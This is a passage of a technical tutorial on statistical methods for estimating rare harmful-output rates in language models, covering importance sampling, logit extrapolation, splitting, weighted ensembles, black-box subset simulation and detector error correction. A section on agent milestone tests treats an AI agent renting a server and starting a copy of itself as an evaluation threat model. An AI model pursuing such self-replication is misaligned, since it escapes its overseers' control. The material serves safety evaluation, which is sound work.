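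The estimator is still unbiased. In about one experiment out of 10,000, the second wording turns up once and adds 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 to the estimate, making it 8,000 times too high. Averaged over all experiments, these overestimates exactly offset the underestimates in the rest, but someone who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Taking more draws hardly helps. A 95% chance of seeing the second wording at least once requires about 30 million draws from the proposal, but only 37,000 ordinary rollouts. Per draw, the proposal's true variance is 640 times that of ordinary sampling. The proposal looks excellent only because the draws that would reveal this variance almost never occur.

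Drawing some whole rollouts from the original model limits the weights. If a tenth of the rollouts come from it, the second wording has a weight of about 10 instead of 800, and the variance per draw falls to about eight times that of ordinary sampling. But wordings that the modified model rarely produces still turn up no faster than the original model's share of the rollouts allows. With 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing the second wording is still less than 1%, so most experiments would again give an estimate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

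### Why the effective sample size looks fine

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size, which says roughly how many equally weighted rollouts would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

With 100 equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one weight is 100 times as large as each of the others, it falls to about 3.9, because that single rollout supplies about half the total weight. A low value means the estimate depends on a handful of draws.

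In the example with two wordings, all the sampled event-bearing rollouts have the first wording and the same weight, so the effective sample size among them is 100 out of 100, the highest possible. If the draws reflected both wordings in their true proportions, the ratio of effective to actual sample size would be about 1.6 in a million. The formula misses this because it uses only the weights of rollouts we have drawn, and none of those has the second wording. Yang and colleagues say of their own use of the formula that unseen forms can make the true variation in the weights arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

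As another check, the weights of all rollouts, with or without the event, should average about 1. An average far from 1 can mean that the probabilities are wrong or that the proposal misses a large part of the model's output. This check would not detect a proposal that misses the second wording, because that wording accounts for only 0.00008 of the original model's total probability.

This failure has occurred in practice. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how often versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, write insecure code. They fine-tuned the model towards secure code, compared an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) with a later one, and used the difference to build a proposal in which failures are common. They reweighted one batch of 1,024 draws to estimate the failure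 rate of both checkpoints, and compared these estimates with direct counts from each checkpoint.

For the later checkpoint on one of the tasks, the direct rate was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, based on 21 failures. The reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of the direct rate, with a bootstrap interval of 0.8% to 2% of that rate. None of the 21 failing programs appeared among the failures from the proposal. On another task, a single rare failure accounted for most of the estimate, which was 11 times too high, with an interval from 0.19 to 52 times the direct rate. A reader could tell from the width of this interval that something was wrong, but could not tell from the narrow interval on the first task.

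Reweighting worked well where the failure had only one form. On 29 short completions, such as comparing two secret tokens with a plain equality test, the typical error was a factor of 1.35, or 1.19 when a labelled pilot was used to choose the proposal, following Angell and colleagues. The method is much less risky when the evaluator knows that an event can take only one form than when the event is something like "harmful advice", which can take many.

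### Training a proposal to cover more forms

Yang and colleagues try to avoid missing forms of the event while they build the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to raise a score that goes up as the event becomes more likely. The score has to be high for every form of the event, so that none is left out. It can also be high for some other outputs, because the detector later gives those a value of zero, but sampling too many of them wastes draws.

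Training on the score alone tends to push the copy towards whichever form of the event is easiest to produce. To limit this, a penalty measures how far the copy's next-token distribution has moved from the original's at each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the copy's own choices. The program adjusts the penalty's strength during training, raising it when the effective sample size falls below a target. When the penalty was too weak, the copy collapsed onto a few outputs and the estimated rate was far too low, while too strong a penalty kept the event rare in the copy's samples.

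They tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and in a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events were of the form "this token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens", with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. These events are very different from real safety failures, but their true rates can be estimated accurately. We can sample ordinary rollouts and add up the model's probabilities for the target token at each step until it first appears, similar to how we sampled the beginning of a text and computed the end. For the rarest events on the two models, this gave reference rates with relative errors of about 1%.

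For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50 tokens of GPT-2 text, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated estimates. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million draws and took about 950 times as much computing time, even after counting the time Iterative Unalignment spent training the proposal.

Training makes up most of the work, so for commoner events the saving disappears. These are the results for three words that must appear in a given order within ten tokens, at the same accuracy:

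| Words, in order | Probability | Ordinary rollouts | Draws from the proposal | Time for ordinary sampling ÷ time for the method, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

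For the first event, training a proposal took about 59 times as long as ordinary sampling. The two methods took equal computing time at a probability between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. When the three words could come in any order, the event could occur in more ways and the gains were smaller. Estimating the rarest such event, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, took one-eleventh of the computing time of ordinary sampling.

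These results show that a trained proposal can cover many positions and contexts for a known token. They don't show whether it would find an unknown form of a judged behaviour. Yang and colleagues say that the penalty can't recover a form that the score leaves out. In a small test, they trained a proposal to produce the token "connect", then used it to measure events that other tokens could also satisfy. The error grew as they added alternative tokens.

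Their measure of accuracy can also fail to detect this fault, because it accepts any estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability. In the example with two wordings, the proposal would pass even though the estimate is a fifth of the true probability in 9,999 experiments out of 10,000. A method can miss almost nine tenths of the event's probability and still meet the standard.

### Extending a trend instead of reweighting

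Logit path extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, takes another route. It needs a less safe variant of the model with the same vocabulary. At each token, the program blends the two models' scores:

blended logits = (1 − λ) × original logits + λ × variant logits.

The blend is the original model at λ = 0 and the variant at λ = 1. The evaluator measures the event's rate at several blends where the event is common and plots the logarithm of the rate against λ. The points often lie close to a straight line as long as the rate is below about one half. Extending the line to λ = 0 estimates the original model's rate without importance weights. There is no theoretical guarantee that the line is straight, as the method's developers acknowledge.

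They tested extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model never fulfilled in 100 rollouts. They divided these into requests that the model fulfilled at least once in 100,000 rollouts and requests that it never fulfilled in that many, then measured how well each method could tell the two groups apart. Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling.

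Both claims need qualifying. The score depends only on how a method ranks the requests, so a method that made every rate ten times too high would score as well as an accurate one. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier requests, and is only weak evidence of how accurately the method measures a rate. The importance sampling in the comparison drew samples directly from the variant, without the mixing and selection that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights.

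Reichherzer and colleagues provide the missing test of accuracy. Their version, ALE, finds the slope of the line from a single batch. For each sampled failure, ALE computes how quickly the failure's log probability changes with the blend. The average over the failures is the slope of the log failure rate at that blend. They choose the blend with a scan that needs no judging. Of 41 extrapolated rates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the lowest rates were a few in 100,000. These results are encouraging, but they cover one base model and short pieces of code.

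### When one wording grows and another doesn't

A reader of the original announcement raised an objection that applies to any such line. Suppose the original model insults users with the word "buffoon" once in 100,000 rollouts and "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe variant says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. As the blend moves towards the variant, only "numbskull" becomes more common. Extrapolating the fitted line back to the original model then gives an insult rate of one in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

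Putting the two wordings from the earlier example on a path shows how hard such an error is to detect. We assume that each wording's rate changes by a constant factor with each step in λ, and that the variant has the same rates as the earlier proposal. The table gives events per million rollouts.

| λ | First wording | Second wording | Total | Line through the common blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
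| 1 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.75 | 11,900 | 0.5 | 11,900 | 11,900 |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 3 | 1,417 | 1,414 |
| 0.25 | 168 | 15 | 183 | 168 |
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The total follows the line almost exactly until the last quarter of the path. At λ = 0.25, an evaluator would need several thousand rollouts to see one event, and far more to notice that the total is 9% above the line. A good fit at the blends where the event is common is therefore no evidence that the line continues to the original model.

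The same reader suggested limiting how much a blend can raise any one token's probability and giving the excess probability to other tokens, which might include those in the neglected wording. The developers liked the idea but classed it as a way to choose a proposal for importance sampling. It doesn't answer the objection to extrapolation.

The code experiments by Reichherzer and colleagues had mixed results. The table shows four of their 12 harder cases, with each estimate divided by the direct rate. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared in the batch sampled from the proposal.

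| Direct rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 7.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Extrapolation did much better than reweighting in the first case, even though the batch contained none of the programs the checkpoint actually wrote, so the objection does not rule out extrapolation in every case. But its estimate was too low by a factor of about eight in the second case and too high by a factor of five in the third.

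Errors in both directions make sense. A neglected wording makes the estimate too low, as in the example. A blend in which failures are already very common makes it too high, because the rate can't exceed 1, so the curve flattens and the measured slope is too shallow. The two errors can cancel, so a single close match doesn't show that the line was straight.

### Reporting an estimate from a modified model

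The report should give the number of draws, how many contain the event, the effective sample size of the draws that contain it, and the largest weight's share of the estimate. These figures show whether the estimate rests on one or two rollouts. They can't show whether the draws missed a form of the event, so the report shouldn't present them as proof that the estimate is sound.

A second proposal can supply the missing wording if it is built differently. Suppose it produces this second wording in 1% of draws and the first almost never. We take 500 draws from each proposal and divide each rollout's probability under the original model by its average probability under the two proposals. The estimate is then centred on the true 10⁻⁴, with a standard error of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The interval is much wider than before and reflects the actual uncertainty much better.

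Two proposals of the same kind may miss the same forms of the behaviour. In the case with 0% coverage, Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted draws from a second blend, chosen from the same path using a labelled pilot. The first blend gave 1.3% of the direct rate and the second gave 1.6%, so they agreed closely but were both far too low. The extrapolated estimate was about 100 times as high, which was a useful warning that something was wrong. When methods disagree and no single large weight explains the difference, the higher estimate deserves more attention, because missing some forms of the behaviour makes an estimate too low.

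The report also needs a comparison with ordinary sampling at a rate where both methods work. For a prompt with a rate of about 1%, 10,000 ordinary rollouts contain about 100 events, enough to see whether the reweighted estimate agrees. Scoring those 100 rollouts under the proposal is also worthwhile and takes one pass each. If some of them have weights far above any in the proposal's own draws, the proposal is missing a form of the event, and the evaluator can read those rollouts to find out which.

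Passing this check doesn't guarantee success at lower rates. The cases with 0% and 90% coverage are two checkpoints of the same fine-tuned model on the same task, measured from the same batch. For the earlier checkpoint, where about 4 rollouts in 1,000 failed, the reweighted estimate was within a third of the direct rate. For the later one, where about 1 in 8,000 failed, it was about 77 times too low. Further training had changed which failures remained as well as how many. An evaluator should therefore add as many ordinary rollouts of the target as the budget allows and score any events they contain under the proposal. In the example with two wordings, 30,000 such rollouts would have a 91% chance of including the wording that the proposal misses.

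## Can a rare event be measured in stages?

A few thousand rollouts will rarely contain an event that happens once in 10,000, but many of them may get part of the way there. In splitting, the evaluator measures how often rollouts reach an intermediate point, restarts from that point in the ones that reached it, measures how often those get further, and multiplies the rates. In the basic version, the original model generates all the text, so the evaluator doesn't have to build a proposal model.

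### Four stages of one in ten

We need a series of stages, ending with the event itself, such that a rollout can't reach one stage without having reached all the earlier ones. With four stages,

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × P(event | stage 3).

An event with probability 10⁻⁴ might then consist of four steps with probability 0.1 each. The evaluator starts 1,000 rollouts, pauses them at a checkpoint, and gives each a progress score for how close it has come to the event. About 100 score high enough to reach stage 1. The evaluator copies each of these ten times, and the model continues all 1,000 copies with new random draws. About 100 copies reach stage 2, and the evaluator copies those in turn.

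If the errors in the four rates are independent and small, the squares of their relative errors roughly add up. Each stage contributes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, so

relative error = √(4 × 0.009) ≈ 0.19.

Ordinary sampling with 4,000 rollouts has a relative error of 158%, because it produces 0.4 events on average. It would need about 278,000 rollouts to reach 19%. Splitting also generates less text per rollout, since each copy starts from a checkpoint.

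The number of stages matters little as long as no stage is very rare. With the same 4,000 rollouts, two stages with a probability of 0.01 each would give a relative error of 31%, and six stages with a probability of about 0.22 each would give 18%.

### Why copies are worth less than new rollouts

The 19% is a best case that holds only if the 1,000 rollouts in each stage are independent. After stage 1 they aren't, because each rollout shares its opening with nine others.

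Suppose that 20 of the 100 surviving openings lead to stage 2 half the time, and the other 80 never do. The average rate is still 0.1. The ten copies of an opening form a cluster, like repeated rollouts of one prompt, so we can use the same formula. The variance between openings is 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.05, which gives a standard error of

√(0.04/100 + 0.05/1,000) ≈ 0.021.

That is a relative error of 21% for this stage alone, compared with 9.5% for independent rollouts. If stages 3 and 4 are just as uneven, the error of the final estimate is about 38%, twice the ideal. The rollouts that survive stage 2 also descend from only about 20 of the original 1,000, so an unlucky sample at the start affects every later stage.

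Copying doesn't bias the estimate if the evaluator fixes the score needed for each stage in advance. Many programs instead set it during the run, at whatever score the best tenth of the rollouts reach. The evaluator then doesn't need to know the right thresholds beforehand, but this can add a small bias.

### What the progress score has to do

The ideal score for an unfinished rollout would be the probability that it ends in the event. Nobody knows this probability, but *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score doesn't have to estimate it accurately, as long as it separates openings that are more likely to end in the event from those that are less likely to.

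The simplest option is to apply the event's detector to the unfinished text. This works late in a rollout, but early on the detector may not distinguish a story that will turn nasty in its last paragraph from any other story.

A poor score can also make the estimate miss one of the ways the event happens. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions with probability 10⁻⁴. In a fifth of these cases it agrees at once, and in the rest it opens with a warning before giving the instructions. A score that measures how compliant the text is so far will rank the warnings as low as the refusals. If the program drops the lowest-scoring nine tenths of rollouts at the first checkpoint, it drops every rollout that opens with a warning. The remaining stages then give a precise estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the true probability, and repeating the run gives the same answer.

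The product formula fails here because the event can occur in rollouts that never reached stage 1. One remedy is to keep some of the low-scoring rollouts and give them more weight.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Liu and colleagues measure rare events in stages, using a method adapted from molecular simulation. Each of N rollouts starts with a weight of 1/N. At every checkpoint, the program sorts the unfinished texts into groups called bins and gives each occupied bin about the same number of rollouts. Within each bin, it draws the texts to continue in proportion to their weights, then divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the rollouts in which it occurred.

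For example, suppose 1,000 texts of equal weight fall into ten bins. A promising bin with two texts has a total weight of 0.002, so if we copy them until there are 100, each copy gets a weight of 0.00002. A bin with 500 texts has a total weight of 0.5, so if we cut it to 100 texts, each gets a weight of 0.005.

The estimate is correct on average however the program chooses the bins. When the program draws n copies from a bin with total weight W, each draw picks a text of weight w with probability w/W, and each copy gets a weight of W/n. The text's expected total weight after copying is therefore n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w, the same as before.

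A poor score can still make the estimate from a single run inaccurate. In the example with warnings, suppose the low-scoring bin has 0.9 of the total weight and gets 500 of the 1,000 rollouts. A run has about a 4% chance of including a harmful reply that opens with a warning. If it includes one, that rollout adds 0.0018 to the estimate, 18 times the true probability. The other 96% of runs give estimates that are too low.

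Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. The event was a toxic continuation of a story about a girl opening a cabinet. They got their best result when they grouped texts by the model's internal activations before the eighth checkpoint and by a toxicity score from then on. The table shows the results over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The gain is the number of ordinary samples that one sample from the method is worth.

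| How the program grouped the texts | Average estimate | Spread of single runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

With the toxicity score alone, the method did worse than ordinary sampling, so whether it is worth using depends on the choice of bins. Two other versions using activations had gains of 2.02 and 1.01, and all three came from a longer list of settings. Even for the best version, the spread of single runs is larger than the estimate. A gain of 2.16 would reduce the samples needed for a relative error of 10% from about 8 million to 3.7 million.

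Liu and colleagues also compare the average estimates with a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but this comparison is less useful than the gain. The best version comes within 4% of the reference, which is based on about a million ordinary samples. At that rate, the samples contain only 13 events. The reference's 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the comparison can't distinguish an error of 4% from one of 40%.

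In a second test, on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the events weren't very rare. For a request with a reference rate of 2.6%, 1,024 ordinary samples have a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, and the spread over five runs of the weighted method was 0.52 points. For a request with a reference rate of 0.25%, the standard error was 0.16 points and the spread was 0.07 points. The weighted method seems to help only for the rarer event, as the theory predicts, but five runs are too few to measure a spread well.

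Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when someone redefines the event after the run. For another story, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. When the bins were based on activations, the saved samples still gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. Two methods that sample from a proposal built for the original event gave estimates about 60% too low.

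### Learning which openings are promising

An evaluator can also train a score instead of choosing one by hand. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) uses learned "twist functions", which estimate at every token how valuable the finished text is likely to be. For a yes-or-no event, they estimate the probability that it will occur. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend a population of partial samples and repeatedly copy the promising ones.

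These functions are hard to train when the event is rare. As *Foresight* (2026) notes, they usually learn from ordinary runs, which then contain almost no successes. *Foresight* avoids this problem for physical systems that behave the same way forwards and backwards in time. It starts simulations inside the rare state, runs them until they return to a normal one, and reads them in reverse. This method doesn't carry over to language models because they only generate text forwards.

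Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, one of the two proposal-based methods tested above, had a single-run spread of 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ on the cabinet story. Its gain, calculated as in the table, is 0.47, so ordinary sampling would have been more precise with the same number of samples. The gain for the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues is 0.62. These results are for one prompt on a very small model, and measuring the spread of an estimator that occasionally gives huge values takes more than 40 runs.

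In August 2026, four of the five researchers behind the weighted ensemble paper published Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which combines twists with a series of adaptive levels. Liu and colleagues class it with the methods that bias generation towards the event and correct for this with importance weights. Its proposal may therefore miss some forms of the event, a risk discussed in the previous section. Their published comparison uses the 2024 version, so it doesn't show whether the adaptive levels make twists easier to learn.

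### Editing whole completions

Dorman and colleagues work with finished completions instead of unfinished ones. Their program cuts a completion at a random token, has the model generate a new ending, and either accepts or rejects the result. Repeating this produces a Markov chain of completions.

The decision favours completions with a high score, such as one for how hard the text is to read. If the completions are of equal length and the model itself writes the new endings, the program accepts a new version with probability

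min(1, exp(b × (new score − old score))).

The constant b sets the strength of the preference. With b = 0.5, the program always accepts a higher score, and accepts a score 2 points lower 37% of the time. Over many steps, a completion appears in proportion to its original probability times exp(b × score).

To estimate probabilities under the original model, we weight each completion by exp(−b × score). The weights also need a scaling constant, which is the average of exp(b × score) under the original model. When b is large, estimating that average directly is as hard as the original problem, because it depends on rare completions. Dorman and colleagues therefore run chains at several values of b, from zero upwards. These values play the same role as the stages in splitting. Chains at neighbouring values produce similar completions, so the program can estimate the constants together from all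 the samples.

Successive completions in a chain are highly correlated. A cut near the end of the text changes little. A cut near the start replaces almost everything, but the new text often lacks the rare property, and the program then rejects the change. A chain of 10,000 completions may therefore contain far fewer than 10,000 independent ones.

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model small enough that they could also generate millions of ordinary completions to check the estimates. They give bootstrap intervals for the combined estimates and Wilson intervals for ordinary sampling. However, they measured how often the model writes children's stories that are unusually hard to read, which are much easier to score than dangerous advice.

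### When the prompt is random

The methods so far fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random output contains the event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a version of the problem that draws the prompt at random and uses greedy decoding. All the randomness then comes from the prompt, and the task is to estimate how often a given token scores highest.

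The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that sample, so the reference values for the rarest tokens have a relative error of nearly 50%.

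Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often it would produce the token, so it doesn't need to find an example. Their main version of extrapolation splits the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

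Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use. They did this partly because their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) left out this adjustment. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The adjustment may therefore explain much of importance sampling's earlier success.

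They also propose splitting in activation space. The progress score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the event occurs when the score reaches zero. At each level, the program discards the activations with low scores, copies the others, and moves the copies at random, because identical copies would add no information. It undoes any move that takes a copy below the current level.

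The activations come from a distribution that is fitted to real activations and treats each coordinate as independent after a rescaling. If the real activations have a different tail, the estimate is biased however long the program runs. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially for hexadecimal inputs, to this mismatch.

Whether splitting beat activation extrapolation depended on how they measured the error. Extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high. With Wu and Hilton's measure,

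error = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores only 1.4. Extrapolation won on this measure. Splitting won on the squared error of the logarithm, which treats both mistakes equally. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average, but they varied more from token to token.

### Splitting with access only to text

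Neither of those approaches works for a model behind a commercial interface. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and replies. It draws 200 random numbers and uses the token embeddings of a second model, called the surrogate, to convert them into a 40-token prompt, which doesn't have to make sense. It changes a prompt slightly by changing the numbers slightly.

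The technique is called subset simulation, and it closely resembles our example. The program sends 1,000 prompts to the target model, keeps the 100 with the most severe replies, and generates 900 new prompts by randomly changing those 100. It rejects any change that lowers the reply's severity below the current threshold. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also builds on subset simulation, using embeddings.

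For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the event was a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 492 to 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the replies in the last set reached 6,000. The estimate from 3,700 queries is therefore 0.1³ × 0.233 = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. Even if the samples were independent, its relative error would be about 17%.

A reply of 6,000 tokens must first pass 2,243, so the event can't skip a stage. But the program can still miss a prompt that produces a very long reply if all similar prompts produce short ones, because no series of small changes leads to it.

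Whole-number scores can also bias the estimate, because many replies can tie. The program assumes that exactly a tenth of the replies reach each threshold. If 150 of 1,000 do because many have the same length, the true rate for that stage is 0.15, and three such stages would make the estimate 3.4 times too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this bias and that their program doesn't correct for it.

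RARETRAP was checked against ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five independent RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary sampling. The claims about accuracy are limited to the range of probabilities in those checks.

The probability also depends heavily on the surrogate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extremely repetitive replies was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.088% with another. The estimates differ because each surrogate defines a different population of prompts, so neither is wrong. Eshra and colleagues say that the figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

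| Method | What is random | Access needed | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Completions of one prompt | Continuing from any prefix, plus activations for the best version | About a million ordinary samples, with 13 events at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Edited completions, Dorman and colleagues | Completions of one prompt | Continuing from any prefix | Ordinary sampling on TinyStories-8M |
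| Activation splitting, Parulekar and Liu | Prompts, represented by activations | Model weights | 4.3 billion random inputs, for rates of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
| RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues | Prompts built from a surrogate | Text only | Ordinary sampling in four cases |

Only the methods in the first two rows can estimate the event probability for a given prompt. None of the checks combines a large current model with an event as rare as one in a million.

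### Milestones in agent tasks

The agent milestone tests described earlier also work in stages. If an agent has to rent a server, log in, install software and start a copy of itself, evaluators can test each step from a prepared starting point and multiply the success rates.

Suppose the rates are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25, each measured with 50 runs. The product is 0.01, with a relative error of about 44%. The same number of complete runs, 200, would give a relative error of 70% and take much longer.

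This resembles splitting, except that in splitting every stage starts from situations that earlier rollouts reached. A situation that an evaluator prepares may be easier or harder than those the agent would have reached. If it has tidy files where the agent would have left broken ones, the estimate is too high. If it lacks useful information that the agent would have learned on the way, the estimate can be too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, who found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

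The error can be very large when several successes share a cause. Suppose one run in ten begins with a sound plan and passes every milestone, while the other nine fail wherever they start. Tests from prepared states give a rate of 0.1 at each of four milestones. Multiplying these rates gives one in 10,000, although the agent completes the whole task in one run out of ten. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a two-milestone version of this example to show that limits on the average rates aren't enough.

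Proper splitting would give the correct product, 0.1. The evaluator saves the state of a run that passed the first milestone, including the agent's own notes and conversation, and every copy then passes the remaining milestones. If saving everything is impractical, the evaluator can at least collect some naturally reached states and compare their success rate with that of the prepared states.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a limit on the risk from repeated attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. Suppose a task has k milestones with success probabilities of at most p₁ to pₖ. Saved progress divides the milestones into a segments, and a failure sends the agent back to the start of its current segment. Then the probability of completing the task within B attempts is at most

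C(B − k + a, a) × p₁ × … × pₖ.

With four milestones, each with probability 0.01, and 100 attempts, this limit is about one in a million if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It is one in 21,000 if the agent saves its progress halfway, and 3.9% if it saves after every milestone.

They also calculate how many tests without a success are needed to support a given limit. With four milestones, about 1,200 tests are enough to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent given a million attempts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of success, if failures erase all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, about 16 million are needed. They prove that, for very small risks, no valid procedure can do substantially better, and that the best one divides the tests equally among the milestones that remain hard to pass within the available attempts.

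These results don't apply to the example with the sound plan, because it breaks the assumption that past events never raise the agent's chances above the tested rates. The average rate in that example is 0.1, but after one success the chance of the next is 1.

### An interval from independent repeats

The simple formula for combining stages gives intervals that are too narrow, because it ignores the correlation between copies. The safest alternative is to repeat the whole procedure several times and treat each final estimate as one observation. Each repeat needs new initial rollouts, and it should set its own thresholds if the program chooses them during the run.

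Suppose five runs give estimates of 0.8, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.9, all times 10⁻⁴. Their average is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and their standard deviation divided by √5 gives a standard error of 0.15 × 10⁻⁴. With only five runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the average, from about 0.7 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The multiplier falls to 2.26 with ten runs and 2.09 with twenty. The average must include any runs that gave zero. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates instead of the estimates themselves would make the result too low.

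This interval is reliable only if the estimates are spread fairly evenly around their average. The weighted ensemble estimates for the cabinet story weren't. Their standard deviation exceeded their mean and none can be negative, so a few high estimates must have offset many low ones. In the example with warnings, about 4% of runs find the main route to the event, so there is a 41% chance that all 20 repeats miss it. The interval would then be narrow and far too low.

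Repeats with the same settings also share the same systematic errors. Parulekar and Liu found that estimates from repeated runs for one token varied much less than the errors did from token to token, so an interval from repeats would often have excluded the true value. An evaluator should run a second set of repeats with a different progress score, or with a different fitted distribution if the method uses one. If the two sets differ by more than their intervals can explain, at least one has a systematic error, and pooling them would hide it.

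## Which errors does a sampling interval leave out?

The intervals so far assume that the detector classifies every rollout correctly and that the tested rollouts come from the model and conditions the claim is about. If either assumption is false, sampling more rollouts narrows the interval but doesn't correct the resulting error.

### How a good detector gets a rare rate wrong

A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of rollouts with the event that it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of rollouts without the event that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the flagged rate is

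f = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate is 0.001, the sensitivity is 0.90 and the specificity is 0.99. In 100,000 rollouts we would expect:

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The detector flags 1.09% of the rollouts, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and 92% of the flags are false. The 95% Wilson interval for the flagged rate is 1.03% to 1.16%, far above the true rate.

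Missed events matter much less here, because even if the detector missed all 100, the flagged rate would only fall to 1.00%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a judge model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. At a true rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless items would make about half the flags false. Pinterest therefore writes the judge's prompt mainly to reduce false flags.

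A specificity of 0.99 is also optimistic for some judges. In *PROBE* (2026), people and a judge model reviewed 207 cases in which an agent might have broken a rule. The judge flagged 77% of the cases and people flagged 20%. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.27.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If we know s and c, we can solve the equation above for the true rate:

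p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Applied to the example, it gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate.

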